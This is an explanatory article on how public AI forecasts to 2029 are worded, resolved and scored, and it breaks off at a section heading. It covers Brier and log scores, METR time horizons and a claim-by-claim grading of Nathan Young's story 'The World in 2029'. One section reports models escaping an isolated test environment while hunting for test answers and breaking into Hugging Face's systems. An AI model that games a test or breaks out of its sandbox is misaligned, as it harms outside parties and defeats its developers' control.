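# Public forecasts of AI and its effects to 2029: how they are written, settled and scored

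## What makes a forecast one that can be settled and scored

A forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or how they will have changed work, science or daily life by then. People publish such forecasts as bets, survey answers, essays, dated lists and scenarios, which are connected stories of how events might unfold. For example, Nathan Young's 2024 short story "The World in 2029" gives a probability for most of its claims.

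Governments and firms plan around some of these forecasts, but often nobody can tell afterwards which ones came true. Resolving a forecast means settling it as true, false or a number once its date has come. This requires resolution criteria, which are written rules that fix the source, the threshold, the date and the treatment of unclear cases. Scoring a forecast also requires a probability to compare with the outcome.

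Much of the craft comes from forecasting websites and contests. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 63 cents is then a rough estimate that the event has a 63% chance of happening. Manifold hosts markets on almost any subject, mostly in play money. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them into a time-weighted median. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, this median does better than most of the individual forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues used the name "superforecasters" for people they had selected for high accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament of the early 2010s. Researchers now recruit such people to forecast alongside subject experts.

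### From a vague sentence to a claim that resolves

Two people could disagree in 2030 about whether the forecast "AI will do most office work by 2029" came true, without either being wrong. Accountants might still have their jobs while software drafts most of their reports, and one person would call that a hit and the other a miss.

To fix the forecast, the forecaster first has to choose a quantity. "Office work" could mean jobs, hours or tasks, and "do" could mean helping a person or replacing one. Suppose the forecaster chooses tasks finished without human help. The forecast then needs a fixed set of tasks. AI researchers call such a set a benchmark when they use it to score AI systems. This section uses an imaginary benchmark, the Office Task Set, which has 500 assignments from accounting, insurance, law and similar offices. The quantity is the number of those 500 that a single AI system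 completes. The forecast specifies a single system because ten specialised programs together might complete far more. parallel-forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) among the terms that can have many meanings, and "AI" is nearly as ambiguous.

The threshold is easy to make precise by replacing "most" with "more than 250 of the 500". If the forecast said only "most", a generous grader could accept 230 and a strict one could require 400.

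A forecast also needs a success rate, because an AI system that completes a task once may fail at it the next time. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, builds the rate into a measure it calls the time horizon. Its staff time skilled people on a range of tasks, run an AI system on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the system's success rate against the time the people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is often several times shorter, since systems fail more as tasks get longer. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours still fails about half of its two-hour tasks, and few employers would say that it can do the work. For the office claim, a task therefore counts only if the system succeeds in at least 8 of 10 attempts.

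AI companies publish their own scores under conditions they choose, so the forecaster names the results page of the benchmark's maintainers as the one source for the score. However, a named source may fail to confirm something that happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an article from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the question resolved as No because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. One item on Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* is whether the writer wants to forecast what the source reports or the true answer.

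Some readers will take "by 2029" to mean before 2029 begins, and others will take it to mean before the year ends. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell authors to write dates in full and add a time zone. A forecast also needs to specify which event must happen by the deadline. A company might finish a system in November 2029, but the maintainers might not test it until January 2030 or publish the result until March. The claim below uses the publication date because outsiders can check it.

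A question also needs a fallback source because sources sometimes stop publishing data. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert checked 100 of the questions that the paper's software had written in autumn 2025. The expert judged three of them void for lack of data. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and in the other two the permitted sources did not publish the required figures. These questions were fairly carefully written. On Metaculus, where people write the questions and volunteers review them, about 8% of questions have historically been annulled.

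A forecast also needs a rule for unclear cases. Rethink Priorities recounts a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell dishes of cultured meat for under 100 dollars. By the end of 2021 the two sides could not say who had won, because nobody had defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to decide. No writer can foresee everything, and *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* describes two ways to handle this. The writer can specify the details in advance, or state general principles and a procedure for deciding later. Most good criteria do some of both. Writers easily forget to specify what happens if nobody checks whether the event occurred. A claim usually resolves as false because the event did not happen, and Bosse and colleagues found that this is hard to establish for obscure events, since an empty web search doesn't show that nothing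 happened.

With all of this in place the sentence reads:

> By 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2029, the maintainers of the Office Task Set will have published, on their public results page, a result in which a single AI system completes more than 250 of the 500 tasks in version 1. A task counts only if the system succeeds in at least 8 of 10 attempts without human help. If the maintainers stop testing, an independent group's result counts instead, provided the group uses the same tasks and rules and publishes by the same deadline. If there is no qualifying result, the claim is false, or void if nobody has tested a system released in 2029. An arbiter both sides named in advance decides disputes, including any over whether a system's training data included the answers.

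Ronald Howard, a decision analyst, proposed a check for such wording in 1988. An event is well defined if a clairvoyant with access to all future newspapers and instrument readings could say whether it happened. Howard later specified that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge but no judgement, and this lack of judgement makes the test useful. A clairvoyant who knew every fact about December 2029 could settle the long version above, apart from whatever goes to the arbiter, but could not settle "AI will do most office work" without asking what the speaker meant. Metaculus, which credits the test to Tetlock, gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as a question that does not easily pass, because nobody has said how to tell one AI goal from another.

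A precise forecast can cover less than the broad claim it is meant to test. A system could complete 300 tasks in a test while offices carry on much as before, so a forecaster who gives the detailed version the headline "AI will do most office work" has oversold it. To address this, the guidelines recommend asking several narrow questions related to the broad one. For whether the United States will decline as a world power, they suggest its rank by GDP, the dollar's place among reserve currencies and the size of the public debt. For office work, one might add the number of people in clerical jobs or the hours they work.

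### Why "likely" is not enough

The office claim still has no probability. Many writers would just add "likely", but people can read such words as very different odds. Kent (1964) gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability*. Sherman Kent sat on the board that prepared the US government's National Intelligence Estimates. In March 1951 the board wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the board had in mind. Kent told him about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled him because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

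He made a chart that matched a few expressions to numbers. He also wanted "possible" kept for cases where nobody could estimate the odds, with no modifier in front of it. Some colleagues laughed at the scheme, others resisted it on principle, and the chart never became official. In the companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported what 240 intelligence analysts took such words to mean.

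| Expression | Kent's odds | Analysts' most common answer in Wark's survey | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 93%, give or take 6 | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75%, give or take 12 | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | as "probably" | 70% | 83% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | 20% | 85% |
| Could | no odds | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | no odds | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | not allowed | 60% | 49% |

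"Could" and "possibly" cause more problems than "likely", and they are very common in writing about AI. Most of these analysts put "likely" somewhere from 60% to 80%, but they shared a profession, and the 63 policy officers who answered a shorter form tended to give lower numbers for the same words. Wark acknowledges that the survey was informal. Even a range of 60% to 80% leaves the grader to pick the number. Vague dates cause the same problem. For "next few years", 19% of respondents chose two to three years, 30% chose two to four, and 34% chose two to five.

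### Two ways to score a probability

Suppose the forecaster gives the office claim a 40% probability. Neither outcome will prove that number wrong, but a grader can collect many forecasts and measure how far, on average, the stated probabilities were from what happened.

The most common measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt a forecaster to report something other than what he believed. In its present form the Brier score is

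$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where *N* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* the probability stated for claim *i*, and *oᵢ* the outcome, 1 if the claim came true and 0 if not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and 50% on everything earns 0.25. Brier's original also added the squared gap for the opposite outcome ("no rain" as well as "rain"), so it ran from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice today's figure.

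The logarithmic score depends only on *qᵢ*, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, which is *pᵢ* for a claim that came true and 1 − *pᵢ* for one that did not:

$$\text{Logarithmic score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i$$

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the log score to a 1952 paper by Good and write it with a minus sign, so lower scores are better. Metaculus omits the minus sign, so its basic log scores for yes-or-no questions are zero or negative, and higher scores are better.

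Here are five invented forecasts under both rules.

| Claim | Stated probability | Came true? | Squared gap | −ln *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| B | 70% | yes | 0.090 | 0.357 |
| C | 60% | no | 0.360 | 0.916 |
| D | 20% | no | 0.040 | 0.223 |
| E | 5% | yes | 0.903 | 2.996 |
| Average | | | 0.281 | 0.919 |

Someone who gave all five claims a 50% chance would have scored 0.25 and 0.693, beating this forecaster on both measures. The forecaster did worse because of claim E; on the other four claims, the averages are 0.125 and 0.400, which is respectable.

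The two rules differ most at the extremes. If the forecaster had given claim E 0.1% instead of 5%, the squared gap would have risen only from 0.90 to just under 1, while the logarithmic penalty would have more than doubled, to 6.9. At 0%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. Metaculus gives an example near 100%, where moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's logarithmic score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. The site accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

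Both rules share the property that Brier was after. Suppose a forecaster believes a claim has probability *b* and states *p*. By her own lights the squared gap will be (1 − *p*)² with probability *b* and *p*² with probability 1 − *b*, so she expects

$$b(1-p)^2+(1-b)p^2=(p-b)^2+b(1-b)$$

She can't change the last term. The term before it is zero when *p* = *b* and positive otherwise, so she gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she states 70%, 0.25 if she states 90%, and 0.30 if she states 100%. Her expected logarithmic score is −*b* ln *p* − (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope in *p* is −*b*/*p* + (1 − *b*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at the minimum, *p* = *b*.

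Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule "proper" if an honest forecast does at least as well on average as any other, and "strictly proper" if every other forecast does worse. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. An exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, considers a rule that uses the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it. A forecaster with a 70% belief would expect a gap of 0.42 if she stated 70% but only 0.30 if she stated 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

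Even a proper scoring rule can mislead if the grader scores forecasts at the wrong time. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, a question that can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the end. If the site averaged scores only up to resolution, forecasters could get a better score by starting near 100% and dropping later. It therefore averages scores over the full scheduled period, entering zeros after an early resolution. The same problem applies to AI claims with a deadline of December 2029. A grader who counts only the claims settled by 2026 will see mostly early successes, which makes forecasters who gave high probabilities look more accurate than they are.

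### Calibration and discrimination

A single average score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the claims come true. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability come true. Discrimination is how well the forecaster gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not.

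If ten of twenty claims came true, a forecaster who gave every claim 50% was perfectly calibrated, but he didn't distinguish the likely claims from the unlikely ones. Suppose the twenty consisted of ten promising claims, of which nine came true, and ten unpromising claims, of which one did. Two other forecasters could tell the groups apart.

| Forecaster | Promising group | Unpromising group | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
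|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Timid | 60% | 40% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Confident | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The timid forecaster has the worst calibration of the three and still beats the man who always says 50%. The last three columns fit together through a formula that Bosse and colleagues use (they call discrimination "refinement"). Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability, with *nₖ* forecasts in group *k*, an average forecast *fₖ*, and a share *oₖ* that came true. Let *ō* be the share that came true overall. Then

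$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{same for everyone}}$$

The equation is exact when all forecasts within a group are equal. For the confident forecaster it gives 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09.

Saying 50% was well calibrated only because half of the claims came true. On Metaculus, about 30% of yes-or-no questions resolve as Yes. This is their base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened before. Someone who answered 30% to every question would score 0.21, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but still without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. In Brier's own example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. On his scale, which doubles these scores, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42,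 while the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

In real data, too, one forecaster can be better calibrated than another but worse at discrimination. When Bosse and colleagues tested language models on 1,499 forecasting questions, GPT-5 Mini had a slightly smaller calibration error than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), but GPT-5 had better discrimination (0.076 against 0.067) and a better Brier score (0.149 against 0.155). Differences this small are meaningful only over many questions, and checking calibration likewise requires many settled forecasts at each level of probability.

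### Forecasts of quantities

Some forecasts are numbers, such as the highest number of tasks in the Office Task Set that any system will have completed by the end of 2029. A single number doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is, so surveys often ask for three. If a forecaster gives 175 tasks as her 10th percentile, 300 as her 50th (the median) and 425 as her 90th, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the result will be below 175, a 50% chance that it will be below 300, and a 10% chance that it will be above 425. Her 80% range is 175 to 425.

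The three figures also imply a probability for the original claim. If she spreads her probability evenly between 175 and 300, she puts 34% below the threshold of 250 and so about 66% above it. If she is also the person who gave the claim 40%, her answers are inconsistent and she has to change one of them.

Over many such forecasts, about eight in ten outcomes should fall inside the 80% range. A range from 0 to 500 always contains the answer, so a fair score must also penalize width. One standard method penalizes each percentile by its distance from the outcome, multiplied by the percentile's level (0.1, 0.5 or 0.9) if the outcome is above the stated figure, or by one minus the level if it is below. For an outcome of 380, the forecaster's penalty is 20.5 on her 10th percentile, 40 on her median and 4.5 on her 90th, or 65 in total. A rival with the same median and a range from 0 to 500 gets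 a penalty of 90. Metaculus takes a whole probability curve from each user instead of three points, and scores it by the logarithm of the curve's height at the value that occurred. Since the area under the curve is fixed, a narrow forecast is high where the forecaster expected the answer and very low everywhere else.

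## "The World in 2029": a story with a probability on each claim

*The World in 2029* (Young, 2024) describes a narrator's ordinary day five years ahead, when AI is still improving fast and a new culture war has probably begun. Young posted the story on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 2 March 2024. He put a percentage beside most of the claims and linked some of them to prediction markets. The percentages are his own, and he warns at the top that they were "done rapidly".

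Nathan Young knew how to write stricter questions than the claims in "The World in 2029". The blogger Scott Alexander described him as a Metaculus moderator and gave him $5,000 to keep writing questions for the site. In the story, Young chose speed and range over strictness, and included 49 percentages in fewer than a thousand words.

Without the numbers, readers would have had to guess how likely Young thought each claim was. Young uses "perhaps" for a culture war over eugenics (10%), an AI escaping containment (45%) and new nuclear power stations (60%). Kent's colleagues disagreed with each other about what "serious possibility" meant, but Young's own use of "perhaps" varies by 50 percentage points within a single page.

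Eighteen of the 49 percentages are exactly 60%. They include scammers making heavy use of deepfakes, which was a fairly safe prediction in 2024, and cultivated meat becoming common on London menus, which was a riskier one. A forecaster who gives the same number to so many different claims shows little discrimination between likely and unlikely ones.

### Which claims a grader could settle

The claims differ widely in how much work a grader would have to do before settling them.

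| Claim about 2029 | Young's probability | What the grader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trump or Biden won the 2024 US election | 85% | Nothing |
| Xi Jinping is still in charge of China | 75% | A day in 2029 |
| China has attacked Taiwan | 25% | A day, and a rule on blockades and cyberattacks |
| Self-driving cars are in most Western cities | 60% | A list of cities and a type of service |
| Cultivated meat is common on London menus | 60% | A sample of menus and a minimum share |
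| AI regulation has become tighter | 80% | A country and a measure of tightness |
| The singularity feels only a bit closer than in 2024 | 60% | A record of how close it felt in 2024 |
| The world is "a lot" | 65% | A meaning |

The election claim can be settled as written. It came true in November 2024, when Trump won, and its squared gap is 0.0225. That result voided another forecast, in which Young gave 70% to steady growth and boring decisions if Biden won. Young also gave 70% to "more chance of global instability" if Trump won, presumably compared with a second Biden term. A grader can't check that claim because there was no second Biden term to compare with.

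Even the claim about Xi needs a date. The narrator looks back over "the last 5 years", which suggests a date around March 2029, but the title fits any day that year.

The self-driving claim needs more repair. A car that steers itself on a motorway while its owner watches the road might count as self-driving, or the term might be reserved for cars with nobody at the wheel. "In most Western cities" could mean that a few such cars drive there or that any resident can order one. One possible repair is:

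> By 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2029, members of the public will be able to book a ride in a car with no human driver, on board or remote, in more than half of the cities on the attached list. The list contains every city of over 500,000 people in the United States, Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. A city counts if a company has offered such rides there for at least 30 days without a waiting list, according to the company's public booking page or the city's transport authority.

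This test is hard to meet, because the companies would need permission in a great many countries. It would be far easier to meet if the claim covered supervised cars. Young's 60% can't be right for both versions, so anyone who rewords the claim to fix it also has to ask him for a new probability.

The same goes for cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells. Nick Laing, a reader who commented on the forum, pointed out that it could become a novelty at many high-end restaurants without taking a noticeable share of the meat market. A grader could pick 200 London restaurants at random and require that at least 10 have cultivated meat on the menu. By late 2026 that looked some way off. Food Management Today reported that British regulators published their first safety guidance for cell-cultivated products only in December 2025. According to Plant Based News' *Meatly Is Building Europe's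 Largest Cultivated Meat Factory In London*, Meatly wants to supply chicken for pet food, with new products possible from 2027. Three years remain, but a probability of 60% now looks high.

The claim that the world is "a lot" can't be repaired in this way. A survey could ask people whether the pace of change exhausts them, but Young makes that claim separately, also at 60%. He gives 60% to people in AI safety being a little more optimistic than in 2024, which a grader could test only if someone had asked those people the same question in 2024.

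Besides the election, one more claim was nearly settled by late 2026. Young gave a 60% probability that by 2029 anyone would, for a couple of years already, have been able to type a prompt for a simple web app and get a whole interactive website. AI products already do this. Two claims are too few to judge a forecaster by, and most of the others can't be settled until 2029.

### Tasks that took one to ten hours

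Young gives a 60% probability to AIs being "only capable of doing tasks that took 1-10 hours in 2024". This claim looks as if a measurement could settle it, since METR's time horizon, the task length at which a system reaches a stated success rate, is also in hours of human work.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running chart of results. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Blockchain News gives the 80% horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes.

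Whether Young's claim is true depends on the success rate, which he never gave. At 50%, AI had probably passed the ten-hour limit three years early, and the claim is false. At 80%, the same model is well within his range, and the claim is true so far.

The two figures also allow a rough estimate of where the verdict changes. METR's fitted curve is logistic, or S-shaped. For a success rate *p* on tasks of *t* hours, with the length on a logarithmic scale and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, it is

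$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=k\,\log_2\frac{16}{t}$$

Putting in 80% at 3.1 hours gives *k* ≈ 0.585, and the rest follows.

| Success rate required | Longest task, in human time | Young's claim in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | False, AIs can do more |
| 60% | 10 hours | On the upper limit |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | True |
| 91% | 1 hour | On the lower limit |
| 95% | about 30 minutes | False, AIs can't do this much yet |

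A grader who required a 95% success rate would therefore reject the claim for the opposite reason from one who accepted 50%. The figures are approximate. Sixteen hours is a lower bound, and METR warns that measurements above it are unreliable with the current tasks. METR also doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates, such as 99%, because measuring them would require many more tasks.

Even if the claim refers to the 80% horizon, it may no longer hold in 2029. The 80% horizon would stay under ten hours until the end of that year only if it doubled no more than about once every 27 months. Progress has been much faster. METR gives GPT-5, which it added to the chart in August 2025, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on its earlier set of tasks. An increase from there to 16 hours is nearly three doublings in seven months, though the comparison is inexact because the tasks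 changed.

"Capable of" is also imprecise because a system with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So whatever success rate "capable of" requires, GPT-5 was capable of some two-hour tasks and incapable of others.

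The comparison also depends on whose hours count. METR mostly times skilled contractors who are new to the project. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster, so a 16-hour task on METR's scale might have taken an experienced employee less than ten hours in 2024. That could bring even the 50% result back inside Young's range.

METR introduced its measure a year after Young's post, so he can't have had it in mind. When readers asked what he meant, he said he had been trying to use Richard Ngo's terms. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) defines levels of AGI by how long the human competition may work. To count as a "*t*-AGI", a system has to outperform the majority of experts at the majority of cognitive tasks when each expert can spend a period *t* on the job. A one-hour AGI would have to beat experts at tasks like exams, short articles and legal opinions. A one-day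 AGI would also have to beat them at negotiating business deals, developing new apps and reviewing scientific papers. In these terms, Young expected the AI of 2029 to fall between the one-hour level and a little over a full working day.

METR's results can't settle that version. Most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the organisation expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and AI agents did worse on messier ones. To settle Ngo's version, someone would have to choose a broad set of tasks, hire experts and find judges to compare the results.

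Ngo's framework at least suggests that Young's range was reasonable for early 2024. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, and in the discussion of his post he made what he called a "very haphazard" guess that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half. At that rate, *t* would reach about seven hours by December 2029.

One reader of Ngo's post doubted that task length was the right measure. The reader thought language models would soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book but would need new breakthroughs in algorithms to design a new kind of laser sensor, even though each task might take a person a month. Ngo agreed that AI would not manage all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to manage them closer together than people would otherwise think.

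One gradable version of Young's idea could be: "On December 31, 2029, the highest 80% time horizon that METR has published for any AI system will be between 1 and 10 hours." This covers less than he meant, and it would need a fallback in case METR runs out of tasks long enough to measure the best systems at 80%, as it already has at 50%.

### Whether an AI has escaped containment

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged this a few days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. Young had given a 45% chance to an AI escaping containment by 2029, and on a plain reading that claim has come true.

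Many people described the incident in his words. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, does so in an AI-written summary with no official endorsement. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* also says the models escaped containment. By this standard, the first escape may have come earlier, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions models breaking out of test environments before the attack.

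A stricter grader might count an escape only if the AI was trying to get free. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were looking for answers to pass the test, and that a Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An escape made to find answers is still an escape, so this objection seems weak unless the forecast mentions a motive.

Whether this counts as an escape depends more on what has to get out. The models acted on outside machines, but their weights, the files that make up a model, may never have left OpenAI. In September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% chance that anyone would confirm before 2027 that the agents had taken any of the company's weights. If escape means a copy of the AI running where its developer can't switch it off, nobody has shown that it happened.

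Young also puts 75% on the top AI companies still being in control of their models, which gives a hint of what he meant by "escape". Since this and his 45% on an AI escaping add up to 120%, both claims must be true in at least 20% of the futures he imagines. In those futures, an AI has escaped but the top companies have kept control. Unless he was thinking of a smaller developer's AI, his "escape" therefore includes cases well short of a lasting loss of control, and the July incident fits that description.

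Other forecasters have written narrower questions on the same theme. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) covers access to systems outside the AI's designated environment. In July 2025 its 14 forecasters had a median of July 2028 and gave a 25% chance of a date before the end of January 2027. If the Hugging Face incident meets the question's criteria, it came two years before their median. *AI Warning Signs*, a market on Manifold, has a much stricter condition, that an AI system copy itself onto 50 or more devices before 2030 without continued human control. Traders have put the chance at 82%, well above Young's 45% for a vaguer event, which suggests that expectations have risen considerably since he wrote.

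### Whether the numbers fit together

Percentages let readers check a forecaster's claims against each other. Young gives a 90% chance that there has been no singularity, meaning runaway AI progress at enormous speed. One reader found this hard to reconcile with Young's 60% chance that AIs can only do tasks of one to ten hours.

Taken literally, the two numbers leave 10% for a singularity and 40% for AIs outside the one-to-ten-hour range. Suppose that the whole 40% stands for AIs that can do longer tasks, and that a singularity happens only with such AIs. Then

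$$P(\text{singularity}\mid\text{beyond 10 hours})=\frac{0.10}{0.40}=25\%$$

So Young would expect a 25% chance that, if AIs pass the ten-hour mark by 2029, a singularity has already followed. If 10 of the 40 points stood for AIs that still fall short of one hour, that chance would be 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Neither figure contradicts anything else in the story.

The reader's objection was about how fast progress would be once AIs could handle ten-hour tasks. The reader expected companies to use such systems on their own research. If AIs wrote the code, ran the experiments and did the basic data analysis, freeing 80% of researchers' time, the researchers could do five times as much of the remaining work. Five years' worth of labour in one year would probably be enough to find large improvements in the algorithms. The companies' internal models would also be ahead of the ones they had released.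 For these reasons the reader put the chance of a singularity within months or years of AIs handling ten-hour tasks at 15% or more.

If that is right, Young has a problem, because his 60% claim includes worlds where AIs can do ten-hour tasks. A 15% chance of a singularity in those worlds accounts for 9 of the 10 percentage points he gives to a singularity overall (0.60 × 0.15). That leaves one point for the worlds with even stronger AIs, making a singularity only 2.5% likely there, which would be absurd. Someone who accepts 15% for both groups has to lower the 90% to 85% at most. This calculation is harsher than the reader's argument requires, since many of the one-to-ten-hour worlds would have AIs near the bottom of the range, or would have reached the top only shortly before 2029.

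Other readers doubted the speed-up itself. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and one reader noted that if it were limited enough, five times the labour might yield only 1.1 times the research. Another suspected that near-future AIs would handle routine work well but be poor at original ideas. Young leaned the same way, thinking that an AI might be able to set up an online shoe shop, which would take a person one to ten hours, but be no good at AI safety research because it would have seen much less training data for it. The disagreement is over whether "tasks of ten hours" includes ten hours of research.

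Another reader thought both phrases were too vague to put a probability on. The reader argued that very fast progress would surely follow if AIs could match the best human experts on every ten-hour task, but that AIs that only beat most experts on most such tasks, as in Ngo's definition, might still spend much of their time waiting for people. Young described the AI he had in mind as a junior developer who has to be told which feature to build. He defined the singularity as the time when things are undeniably speeding away, and asked the others for a better definition. The reader who had objected suggested AI that is better than 99% of human experts at 99% of tasks. Young said that didn't sound wrong but that he would need to think about it, so his 90% still has no agreed meaning.

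In another passage, it is unclear what a number refers to. Early on, Young gives 30% to a global recession. Later, just after the claim about Xi, he gives 60% to "a major recession" that hurts Europe badly and the United States less. If he means a world recession, the two numbers contradict each other. They are compatible if he means a recession in China, though it would then have to stay mostly regional.

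### What readers could correct

Young gives a 50% chance that people will have eradicated malaria in Sub-Saharan Africa by 2029. A week after Young posted the story, Laing, who works in global health, wrote that the 50% in the linked forecast was for a single country. The region can't be free of malaria until every country in it is, so its probability can't be higher than that of the country least likely to eradicate it. Laing saw no real chance of the whole region doing so by 2029. Readers could find the error only by following the link to the forecast.

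Young put no number on his claim that people see climate change as "a bit less of a significant problem". One reader called this shockingly unlikely and gave it 5%. The reader argued that even if the world had nearly ended its net emissions, which they thought 10% likely, warming would continue unless governments had widely adopted geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the planet), and governments would then be quarrelling over its side effects. This is a good argument that the problem will remain, but Young's claim is about how people see it. Public worry can fall while temperatures rise if wars or AI take up people's attention. A yearly poll on the most important problems would be a fairer test than the temperature record, and 5% seems too confident without one.

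The main strength of the format is that Young could write the story quickly and people with no interest in resolution criteria could enjoy it, while the separate probabilities let readers dispute one claim without taking on the whole story. A reader named Mjreard thought 60% was too high for cultivated meat in London and had set up a prediction market on it by the day after the post. Another reader asked what the most expensive AI model would cost to build. Young admitted that he was not good at sizes and offered a 30% chance of more than 5 billion dollars. The reader replied that this implied a 70% chance of 5 billion or less, and asked what would hold spending down through 2029 when companies already seemed to be planning models costing 1 to 3 billion.

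One reader preferred Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 to Young's story, and another found the small percentages distracting. Young explained that he had meant the market links as places to disagree, and that leaving out his own numbers, as he had at first, felt worse. He had ended the post by asking how to improve the next one, and Laing asked for a couple more forecasts on global health.

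## Essays and public remarks that give a date but no criteria

Young gave a probability for almost every claim, but many better-known forecasts of AI give only a date. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that he expected AGI by about 2027, meaning AI that could do the cognitive work of human professionals. Nine months later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. People have since graded both forecasts, and much of their disagreement is about what the two men meant.

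### What Aschenbrenner said about 2027

In the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner bases his argument on growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, which he counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train the best models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. He put the total growth from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and said models had gone from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's. He expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model use a computer or work on a problem for longer. Together, he expected these gains to produce another jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

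A grader can roughly check the growth in computing power. The AGI forecast is harder to check because Aschenbrenner described AGI in several ways within one chapter. He found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Later he wrote, "We are on course for AGI by 2027", and said such systems could automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. An AI that ran experiments at OpenAI but couldn't replace an accountant would meet the first description but not the second.

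"Strikingly plausible", like Kent's "serious possibility", doesn't state a probability. If 2027 ends without AGI, Aschenbrenner can fairly reply that it had been plausible, and he did warn that "the error bars are large". The date is also imprecise, because the chapter uses both "by 2027" and "by the end of 2027", which are a year apart.

Readers tended to drop the essay's hedge. Two months after the essay came out, Kannegieter (2024) summarised it in *AI Timelines and National Security* as an argument that AGI "will arrive", and described AGI as technology that does complex knowledge work at or above the human level.

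### Gradings of the same essay

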